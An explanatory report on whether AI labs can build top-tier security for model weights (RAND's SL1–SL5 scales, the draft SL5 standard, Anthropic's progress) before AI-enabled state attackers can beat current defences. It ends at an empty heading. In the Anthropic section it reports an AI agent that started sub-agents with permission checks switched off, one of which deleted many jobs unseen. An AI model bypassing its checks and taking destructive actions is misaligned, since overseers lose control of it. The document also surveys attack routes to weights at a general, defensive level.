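# The timing race between AI laboratory security and AI-enabled state attackers

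## Model weights, state attackers and the five security levels

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want copies. Defences that might stop a determined state take years to build. Meanwhile, AI models are getting better at breaking into computer networks, and states can use them for that purpose. The timing race is over whether the stronger defences will be ready before AI-enabled state offence (cyber operations in which AI systems do a material share of the skilled work) can defeat the defences now in place.

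### Weights and the ways to reach them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of data until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

The standard work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It singled out the weights because producing them takes expensive computing power, data and years of research. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief avoids these costs but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He also needs the model's architecture, the structure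 the weights fit into, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions, which remain on the developer's servers.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND publication (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the theft of training techniques and design know-how. These are useful only to someone who also has the chips, data and engineers to apply them, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" and the thief can retrain it for his own ends.

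Theft of model weights may also go unnoticed, because an intruder can copy the file without altering the original, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the 2024 report. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so moving them out of a building or across a network takes time and leaves traces that a smaller secret would not. But a company that sells access to the model has to serve customers over the internet at all hours, which limits how far it can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

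RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Attackers can exploit software flaws, including zero-days, which are vulnerabilities still unknown to those who could fix them. They can steal credentials, trick an employee into handing them over, or find a less protected copy of the weights. They can bribe or blackmail an insider, plant one, or gain access through a supplier of equipment, code or services. They can also eavesdrop on communications, or enter the premises and tamper with the hardware. A few techniques are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against various kinds of real systems.

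Many of these routes are independent. A laboratory with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, and spending more on software will not prevent that. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about the purely digital routes. They disagreed much more about side channels (signals such as stray electromagnetic emissions), physical access, suppliers and human agents. They also disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do.

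### The two scales

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, so RAND drew up two matching scales. The operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, grades attacking operations by staff, budget, time, infrastructure and access. The security level scale, SL1 to SL5, grades defences by the class of operation they can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales without change in July 2026.

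| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | What else the attacker has | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing prepared | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
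| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
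| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, over years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation one week and then put its best people on an OC5 operation for three years. RAND estimated that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. OC5 operations are rare because they are expensive, as the budget column shows. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and a single operation at the OC5 ceiling would cost more than a quarter of that, though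 spread over several years.

The dollar figures also understate a state's capabilities. A criminal group that needs a zero-day in a popular browser has to buy or find one, while a state service often already has one from earlier work and can reuse it at little extra cost. For this reason, RAND warned against judging a system's security by what it would cost to break into it from scratch. It added that most state operations known to its national-security interviewees had never become public.

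For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need. The lists are cumulative and grow steeply. For example, the number of independent security layers between an attacker and the weights rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND presented the benchmarks as calibration for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

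### What the top level promises

The definition of SL5 is worded much more weakly than those of the lower levels. Levels 1 to 4 describe systems that "can likely" thwart their attackers, whereas SL5 describes a system that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations. The claim could be wrong, and even if it is right, some operations could still succeed.

The hedge reflects disagreement among the people RAND consulted. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It also judged that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was not then feasible.

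Later users of the scale have tended to shorten the phrase. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, describes a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, omitting the words "claimed" and "most". The draft assumes the same attacker as RAND, with 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. The shorter wording is not a stronger assurance. A laboratory that reaches SL5 will have made theft by a leading state much harder and more expensive, but its own experts may still disagree about whether it is safe.

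### Why a level depends on the attacker

A security level depends on both the defence and the attacker, so it can change when only the attacker changes. The way RAND constructed the levels shows how this can happen.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Those who commented on a given attack vector estimated how feasible it was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and RAND roughly averaged their answers. As a starting rule, RAND assigned each measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1. It adjusted the lists after further consultation but kept the principle that each level contains the measures its attacker's abilities make necessary.

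Suppose an attack technique scores 1 for OC3 groups and 3 for OC4 groups. The countermeasure belongs to SL4, and a laboratory at SL3 can reasonably do without it because OC3 groups are unlikely to manage the attack. If an AI model then lets a group of ten do what used to take a hundred specialists, and the OC3 score rises to 2, the countermeasure belongs to SL3 under RAND's rule. A laboratory without it is no longer at SL3, even though its own security has not changed. RAND identified eight such vectors, which are likely infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the two upper ones. It also noted that its scores described feasibility at the time of writing and that some might change substantially.

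This is an inference from RAND's definitions, and nobody has yet tested it by rescoring all the vectors with AI-equipped attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examines a related effect, target uplift, which is the extent to which AI lets an attacker who used to pick small victims take on larger and possibly better-defended ones. It looks for this effect by comparing ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on small and large enterprises, and disruptive attacks by OC4 groups on small and large infrastructure. None of these scenarios is a theft of weights, and the paper presents its results only as indications because no simple equation yields target uplift.

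The same study defines volume uplift, which works differently:

Volume uplift = (attempts × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts × actors, without AI)

Attackers can raise their odds of success by making more attempts, without becoming more skilled. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. As an illustration, if a defence stops each attempt with a probability of 95 per cent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts on one target are seldom independent, because defenders learn from the failures. Still, a defence that "can likely thwart" one operation is less reliable against an attacker who can run many. The study's largest volume uplifts were in phishing by OC1 attackers and data breaches by OC2 attackers,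 the least capable groups, so the effect may not be as large for state operations.

The argument has limits, because AI can replace only some parts of operational capacity. A model can supply expertise in finding software flaws and can work through the night, but it cannot supply legal cover, a tap on a telecommunications network or an agent recruited ten years ago. An OC3 group with an excellent model therefore comes to resemble an OC4 group on digital routes but stays at OC3 on the others. How much protection this gives varies by laboratory, since one open route may be enough. A state already has the cover, the taps and the agents, so skilled labour may well limit the number of ambitious operations it can run at once, and AI could make that labour plentiful.

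Defenders have AI too, and if both sides improved at the same pace, the levels would stay roughly where they are. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, doubts that defenders will keep pace without outside intervention. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he argued that attackers can use a new tool on existing weaknesses at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and deploy it across critical systems. He also expected AI to strengthen less-resourced adversaries in particular. His argument about incentives and procedures carries less weight for a laboratory that can use its newest model on its own code before anyone outside has access.

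*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose policy ties its security levels to the "goals and principles" in RAND's framework rather than to the concrete measures. As attackers improve, the same measures provide less protection, so a company that promised the goals has to keep strengthening its security to stay at the same level, while one that promised only the measures can keep its promise without doing so.

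### Two dates

The race is over whether a laboratory can get stronger defences, at SL4 or SL5, working before a state can use AI to defeat the laboratory's current ones. If the state gains that ability first, the time until the stronger defences are working is an exposure window, in which theft by an AI-enabled state would probably succeed.

Both dates are uncertain by years. For the first, RAND suggested in 2024 that the most demanding measures might take about five years, while Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be within reach by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology considered it likely that, by default, AI would automate AI research before any laboratory reached SL5. The second date depends on how fast offensive capability grows and how soon it spreads from the country whose companies built it to other states. *After Mythos*, by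 the think tank IAPS, put China's AI ecosystem roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

In one sense the second date has already passed. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, judged the security of frontier AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3, which by definition offers no assurance against the standard operations of a leading intelligence service, with or without AI. The weights have been protected from such services so far perhaps partly by the defences and partly because elite operators are scarce and have other targets. AI could ease that scarcity, turning an operation that a few states can carry out occasionally into one that more states can carry out often. A laboratory would see no change in its own systems when that happened.

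## Why the highest security levels take years to build

A laboratory can reach SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees, in months, but SL5 takes years. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. When Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026, they aimed to put SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029 and argued that companies had to start at once.

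Both documents adapt NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general list of security controls. The SL5 draft contains only about forty controls, roughly a sixth as many as the SL3 framework, because it covers the measures with long lead times (the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order) and leaves the rest for later versions. The shorter list therefore takes several times as long to carry out. A measure's lead time depends on whether a company can buy or configure it, or whether someone first has to design, build or train something.

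Under RAND's 2024 benchmarks, a laboratory at SL3 keeps its weights in a few central places, requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, installs critical updates on staff devices within two days and employs at least two dozen security staff. Management can order most of these measures immediately. At SL5, the laboratory needs a completely isolated network, armed guards and hardware that engineers have formally proved correct. RAND noted that several of the SL5 measures did not yet exist, although it had left out any that needed novel research.

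The SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and is based at the Institute for Security and Technology. By the time of the draft, its technical track had about 100 people, including security engineers from the laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but do not imply that either endorses the text. The people who set the 2028/2029 date therefore know how laboratories work, but they mean it as a goal rather than a forecast.

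Thiergart and colleagues say the long-lead items take years but give no figure in months for any single item. The items are slow for quite different reasons.

### Isolated networks and weight enclaves

Under the standard, a laboratory trains its most sensitive models and runs them for internal use on a network with no outside connection. The few systems that need direct access to the weights sit in smaller isolated areas of that network, called weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and researchers cannot program there interactively. Experiments, including those that AI models design and run themselves, take place in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

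A physical limit on outgoing data backs up the other defences. Even if all of them fail, a thief still has to move a very large file through a very narrow channel:

Time to leak a copy = effective size of the weights ÷ permitted outflow

RAND suggested, as an example for SL4, limiting the data that leaves in a year to 5 per cent of the weights' size, so that stealing a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief may need much less than a full copy, because a compressed version can still perform well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advised developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file. At one-tenth of the size, the theft would take two years if the thief could use the whole allowance unnoticed, and a top-priority state operation can last that long. A tighter limit would slow the theft but leave less capacity for legitimate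 work. RAND thought the threshold needed more research, and the SL5 draft lets each laboratory set its own.

Changing how people work will probably take longer than buying the network equipment, because many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give users full access to the weights. Engineers have to move each of these tools into an enclave or rebuild it so that only small results come out. They can start this work with today's hardware but cannot finish until the enclave's building and chips are ready.

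### Buildings

Every place where staff can access the SL5 network, including remote offices, has to be a "Red Zone". The rules for these zones draw on Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the US standard for the sealed rooms where officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power conditioning stops eavesdroppers from learning anything from the power line. Staff enter through mantraps, which are small vestibules with two interlocking doors. Racks that process protected weights need additional shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

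Much of this has to be planned before construction starts. Thiergart and colleagues want designers to build the shielding into the structure as far as practicable and to choose the site with the outer layers of protection in mind. They think a company cannot add such capabilities to an existing data centre at short notice.

The specification is still a draft, and it does not yet specify how much shielding the racks need or whether an enclave requires its own rack, room or building. Which parts of ICD 705 apply also depends on whether the laboratory wants to prevent only theft or sabotage as well. A company that starts building now may have to rebuild, but waiting for the final text delays construction. The draft removes one possible delay by letting the company's own chief security officer approve the facility in place of a government accreditor, though it lists as an open question whether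 this gives meaningful assurance.

The most detailed public plan for such a building is in Nevo's sprint proposal, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Government agencies would first study feasibility, including whether they could convert an existing facility. They would then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale construction would begin only after the pilots succeeded. Nevo put the cost at tens of billions of dollars. He didn't say how long any stage would take, but since the stages run in sequence, a full-scale site is unlikely to be quick.

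### Accelerators that shut out their host

AI accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run models. Each normally works under a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data and can read its memory, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights. The SL5 standard requires the accelerator to control the host's access instead. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, then encrypts its results before restoring access. Accelerators must also encrypt what they send each other, prove their identity, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering, because the weights are unencrypted while the chip computes with them.

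Commercial chips offered only part of this when the draft appeared. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, memory isolation depended on a protected area of the host's processor, and the manufacturers' threat models excluded physical attacks. In 2024, RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, was the next strategic step. They considered it feasible in the near term. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance among the remaining tasks and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing, but the company's disclosed interests are mainly in testing, auditing and standards,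 not chips.

Chip security is hard to speed up because the features have to be in the design before tape-out, when the design goes to the factory. A laboratory must state its requirements while the vendor is still settling the architecture. If it does so too late, it has to wait for the next generation of chips.

A laboratory could close one of the gaps in software, without the vendor's help. A compromised host might combine permitted operations in a way that leaks data. The laboratory can prevent this by allowing only larger operations that it has checked in advance, though this makes the engineering more complicated. The restriction does not prevent tampering or limit the host's control over memory.

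### Vetted staff

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level, called custodians, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. A custodian must escort everyone else, including vendors' technicians, at all times. A laboratory therefore cannot operate or repair anything in a working Red Zone until it has vetted enough custodians, so the other parts depend on vetting.

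The standard US government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) considered government clearances too slow for the industry and noted that its technical staff includes many foreign citizens. The SL5 draft uses a private process instead. Employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and those at the two highest levels also go through verified interviews. New staff can get provisional access, with extra safeguards, during the checks.

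Private screening should be faster, but it draws on less information because a company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain. Legal obstacles also make it unclear how far employers can monitor staff in states such as California and Illinois. It is also unclear how to apply an equivalent standard of screening to people who have lived mainly abroad.

The number of people who must work under SL5 restrictions may be manageable. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole organisation to work in sealed rooms, since most laboratory work needs no direct read access to the full frontier model. RAND's SL3 benchmark already limits direct access on an isolated network to 50 people. But the laboratory also needs guards, technicians and security staff, and at SL4 RAND wanted a security team of about 100, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state attackers. Few people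 have that experience, and no training course can provide it quickly.

### Checked suppliers

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every protection the chip is supposed to provide. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask companies to inventory their suppliers and to write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. They also ask companies to inspect critical components physically, for example by X-ray, and to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. At least two encryption devices from different manufacturers must protect any link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

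The contracts have to be signed early because they shape the chips and equipment that arrive years later. Making the components domestically or through a trusted source would be more thorough, but Thiergart thought there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. The draft relies instead on inspection, diversity and compensating controls.

Software suppliers may cause as much delay as hardware suppliers. For SL5, RAND wanted all software to come from the laboratory itself or from an extremely reliable source. It doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass even the stricter SL4 review, because they depend on so much outside code. It expected that securing or replacing them would take a great deal of work. According to the IFP essay, the code at leading laboratories can run to billions of lines.

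Training data also comes from outside, and an adversary can plant material in it that corrupts the model. The standard requires laboratories to hold all incoming data in a separate area until it passes screening, but acknowledges that existing screening methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It expresses hope for a research breakthrough but does not predict when, or whether, one will come.

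### An illustrative critical path

The total time is much shorter than the sum of the individual steps, because many of them can be done at the same time. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the earliest finish date. In the schedule below, the order of the steps follows from the requirements just described, but the durations are assumptions. They don't include time for the unsolved research on screening data or for any change in the law, nor do they subtract any time AI might save.

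| Step | Waits for | Assumed months | Done by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Settle the design and requirements | Decision to build | 6 | 6 |
| B. Design secure accelerators with a vendor | A | 18 | 24 |
| C. Check suppliers and agree contracts | A | 12 | 18 |
| D. Manufacture and deliver accelerators | B, C | 9 | 33 |
| E. Choose a site, plan and build the facility | A | 24 | 30 |
| F. Rebuild software and working methods | A | 24 | 30 |
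| G. Set up vetting and clear the first custodians | Decision to build | 18 | 18 |
| H. Install and test everything together | D, E, F, G | 3 | 36 |
| I. Switch SL5 on | H | 6 | 42 |

The critical path runs through tasks A, B, D, H and I and takes three and a half years. Vetting could slip by 15 months without moving the end date. If the vendor saves six months on the chip design, the laboratory finishes only three months earlier, because it then has to wait for the building and the software. A year's delay to the building would push the end date back by nine months.

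With these durations, a laboratory that started in March 2026, when the draft appeared, would finish in September 2029, near the end of the Task Force's target period. One that started in October 2026 would finish in April 2030. Different assumptions would shift these dates by a year or more in either direction. Under any assumptions, a company that completes SL3 and SL4 before talking to a chip vendor delays the whole schedule by the time those levels take. In 2024, RAND generally recommended finishing one level before investing in the next, but suggested that an organisation in a hurry might begin the slow parts of the higher levels in parallel.

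### What has to exist before the six-month switch

The Task Force aims for laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. It does not expect them to run at SL5 all the time from 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the activation period as three to six months.

The six months cover only the last row of the schedule. Before they start, the laboratory needs a shielded building large enough for the work, with secure accelerators installed, as well as vetted custodians, software that runs in an enclave, and suppliers under contract. It can then use the six months to move the weights, cut the remaining outside connections and get its researchers used to the new rules. On the same assumptions, a laboratory that has prepared nothing would need about 42 months, however urgent the decision.

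The option also costs money before anyone uses it. The owner has to pay for special buildings and chips while running them at a lower level or leaving them partly idle. It also has to keep staff ready, which under the standard includes rescreening custodians every 13 months. Nevo doubts that companies will pay enough voluntarily. In the IFP essay, he argued that they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system, and that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Thiergart proposed rewards for higher security, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

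### Five years, three years or two

RAND is often credited with estimating that SL5 would take about five years, but the detailed parts of its 2024 report are less definite. According to the conclusion, some of the efforts SL5 demands "may require years to implement", and the list of SL5 measures gives no durations. A summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* applies the figure to the whole level, which "could take 5 years of R&D". Five years from 2024 would be 2029, but it is safer to treat the figure as a rough guess about the slowest measures than as a timetable for a laboratory.

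The IFP essay's much shorter figure of two to three years covers the period in which the White House would coordinate the agencies involved to develop the tools for SL5, so that government or industry could deploy them quickly later. Full-scale facilities come last in a sequence of steps for which the essay gives no dates. Nevo also wrote that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it.

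In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave the Task Force three years to create the option, or until 2028. She also said that the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years, and that the effort was probably about three years late. She based the one to two years on how soon she expected human-level AI, so that figure is an estimate of when the defences would be needed and is little evidence of how fast anyone can build them. None of these figures comes with a published schedule to check it against, and the agreement on 2028 or 2029 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same small group of specialists produced most of the estimates.

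### Questions the standard leaves open

Two of the uncertainties that Thiergart and colleagues list could change the schedule considerably.

One question is whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state willing to spend years placing or recruiting an agent. If not, laboratories will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A new law could easily take longer than the 15 months of slack that vetting has in the schedule above.

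Another question is whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. The draft allows such links between sites for ordinary traffic on the SL5 network, but it requires each weight enclave to stay within a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything above the outflow limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

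This restriction complicates distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model and constantly exchange updates. One speculative workaround is a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers would carry the updates between sites once a day. If no such method works well enough, a laboratory has to fit its whole training run into one secure facility. That facility would need to be larger and would probably take longer to build, so the laboratory could end up waiting for the building rather than the chips.

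### Can weights in daily use be safe?

The RAND experts who believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation were questioning whether SL5 is achievable at all. A narrower and more practical dispute is about protecting weights in daily use, which is harder than protecting a file in a vault. A model that answers questions all day has its weights decrypted inside thousands of chips and constantly sends output to people the laboratory may know nothing about.

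Nevo told AI Frontiers that when an AI system is connected to the internet, there is no reliable way to be sure that nobody can extract its weights through the connection. Engineers know from decades of trial and error that they can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, he said, but nobody has comparable experience with models. Researchers have already recovered whole chunks of one of OpenAI's models by querying it. According to Thiergart, one unsolved problem is whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep running models at all.

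Optimists can point to a design RAND proposed, which would store the weights in a tamper-proof device that can answer queries and carry out limited further training but has no function for releasing the weights. It is modeled on the hardware that protects the master keys behind secure websites, which stay secret even though the whole internet relies on them. A frontier model's weights are in one respect easier to protect, because they are too large to be copied out as quickly as a key. However, RAND knew of no working example and listed several unsolved problems, such as how to copy weights to new devices when demand rises. The device also would not prevent abuse of the legitimate interface.

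Much of the disagreement is about output limits. Some of RAND's experts thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and crippling. Who is right probably depends on who the users are. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent of its size per year allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens, which would support a handful of conversations at a time from each protected copy. A public service with millions of customers could not operate under such a limit, but a research group might, particularly if the long intermediate reasoning stays in the enclave and only conclusions come out.

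Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard around the second case. Their main example is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They rule out any publicly accessible system on the SL5 network. SL5 looks attainable for internal use on the evidence so far, though nobody has built it and researchers will ask for labour-saving compromises that could weaken it. No proven design exists for a model that the public can query. A laboratory that activates SL5 would therefore probably have to withdraw its most capable model from the market, or never release it, and sell a weaker one. The prospect of losing that revenue could delay the decision even at a company that is otherwise ready.

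## How far the laboratories have got

In its second Risk Report, from August 2026, Anthropic says it cannot yet protect its model weights from a state that attacks with new chains of zero-days, and that no other frontier developer can either. This account comes from a security blogger's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A laboratory in that position still has most of the SL5 build-out to do, so the important question is how much of the slow work each company has started.

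Anthropic is the easiest company to follow because it publishes dated goals and logs its changes to them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published policies on securing model weights, but these are better evidence of the companies' plans than of the security they have built.

### Who Anthropic's defences are meant to stop

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its most capable models run under the third, ASL-3, which it introduced in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes security measures against non-state attackers only.

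Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists more exactly the attackers that ASL-3 excludes: state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group may include many employees, since Anthropic counts anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. States and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August. In fifteen months, the company has released several generations of more capable models without claiming protection against a stronger class of attacker.

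RAND's SL3 is meant to stop both crime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Anthropic claims protection against the syndicates but only against the less capable insiders, so by its own account it falls somewhat short of SL3 on insider threats.

The February report lists ten controls. A second employee must approve access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and staff log in with physical security keys. Privileged users must prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects commands they send from an unapproved network location. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. SL5 includes stricter versions of several of these controls. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, as ai.rud.is pointed out.

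The August report also describes failures that are relevant to weight security, although nobody took any weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software query a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

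In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee's AI use or the sub-agents, so the company found out only from the damage. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, and a patient insider might exploit the same gap.

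In April, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk update on Mythos Preview that it had found errors in its security processes and that it considered its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy used to require

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to match its security to what its models could do. It said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect the weights from state-level attackers, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic had built such a model before it could stop those attackers, it would have had to hold the model back or break its promise.

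The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and puts the plans in the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which Anthropic can revise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Defence against states used to be a condition for going ahead with the most capable models but is now an aspiration, and the roadmap's headline goals do not include achieving it by a given date.

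Anthropic gave several reasons for its new policy. In its February report, it called the old lists of required controls "overly rigid". When it announced the policy, it also argued that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone, citing RAND's 2024 judgement on SL5. Anthropic also argued in the report that by staying at the frontier it could make safety practices practical for others and inform the world about AI. It believes these benefits outweigh the risks of continuing, which it rated as low.

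Critics reply that a promise is worth little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wants laboratories to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons for an exception. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but thinks the bar for changing them should be much higher. He is writing about risk thresholds in general, and he also credits Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly good release decisions.

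Both sides are partly right about security against states. RAND's judgement supports Anthropic on SL5, but RAND did not judge SL4 to be similarly out of reach, and SL4 is the level meant to stop most standard state operations. The old rule also gave management a commercial reason to start the slow work early, because late security could have held up the next model. Without that rule, the pressure to start early has to come from somewhere else. Anthropic hopes public goals will serve as a "forcing function" to coordinate its departments, as it believes the RSP did for ASL-3.

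### The isolated-network project

Anthropic's work on isolated networks gives some idea of how much pressure the roadmap exerts. On 19 February 2026, the company promised to choose between one and three ambitious security projects by 1 April, each of which should answer its main open questions within six months. The list of candidates survives in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and superseded goals, and it overlaps a good deal with the slow parts of the SL5 standard. It included:

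- a small-scale research environment on isolated networks;
- a study of using confidential computing throughout model development;
- a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs;
- a pilot in which researchers would work with models only through software interfaces, without touching the raw weights.

By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two projects, the isolated environment and what it then called provable inference. Provable inference attaches a kind of signature to a model's output so that Anthropic can check which weights produced it. This would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one. Confidential computing and vetting did not become roadmap projects, though Anthropic may be working on them elsewhere.

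Anthropic planned to use an isolated environment to simulate, at very small scale, cut-off networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September to put the resources into hardening its existing systems. It added that initial discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might be developed.

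There is a good case for that choice, because a laboratory with ordinary weaknesses gains little from a shielded room, while repairs to its existing systems help against every class of attacker. But hardening does not shorten the wait for secure chips and buildings. If isolation takes three years or more, doubts about having it within two are a reason to start the slow parts immediately or to plan openly for a period without it.

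Anthropic reported the outcome on 19 October. It had built a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security and run workloads in it to test how much productivity would fall. It had examined the systems that would take longest to change before it could work "air-gapped", with no outside network connection. It had also listed the controls it needed and started to put them into production, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had prioritised other work over physical security controls, although these had been part of the plan since February.

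Anthropic considers the substantive parts of the goal broadly achieved. The company should at least learn from the prototype how much isolation hinders its researchers. The October update doesn't include a measure of this, the cost and time estimates planned for the first phase, or any indication of whether the company is still sceptical. Running models in isolation would be a real advance, but training them that way is a larger task, and the update has no date for either. Anthropic has removed the completed goal from its roadmap, and none of the remaining headline goals concerns isolated networks.

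### Hardening by July 2027

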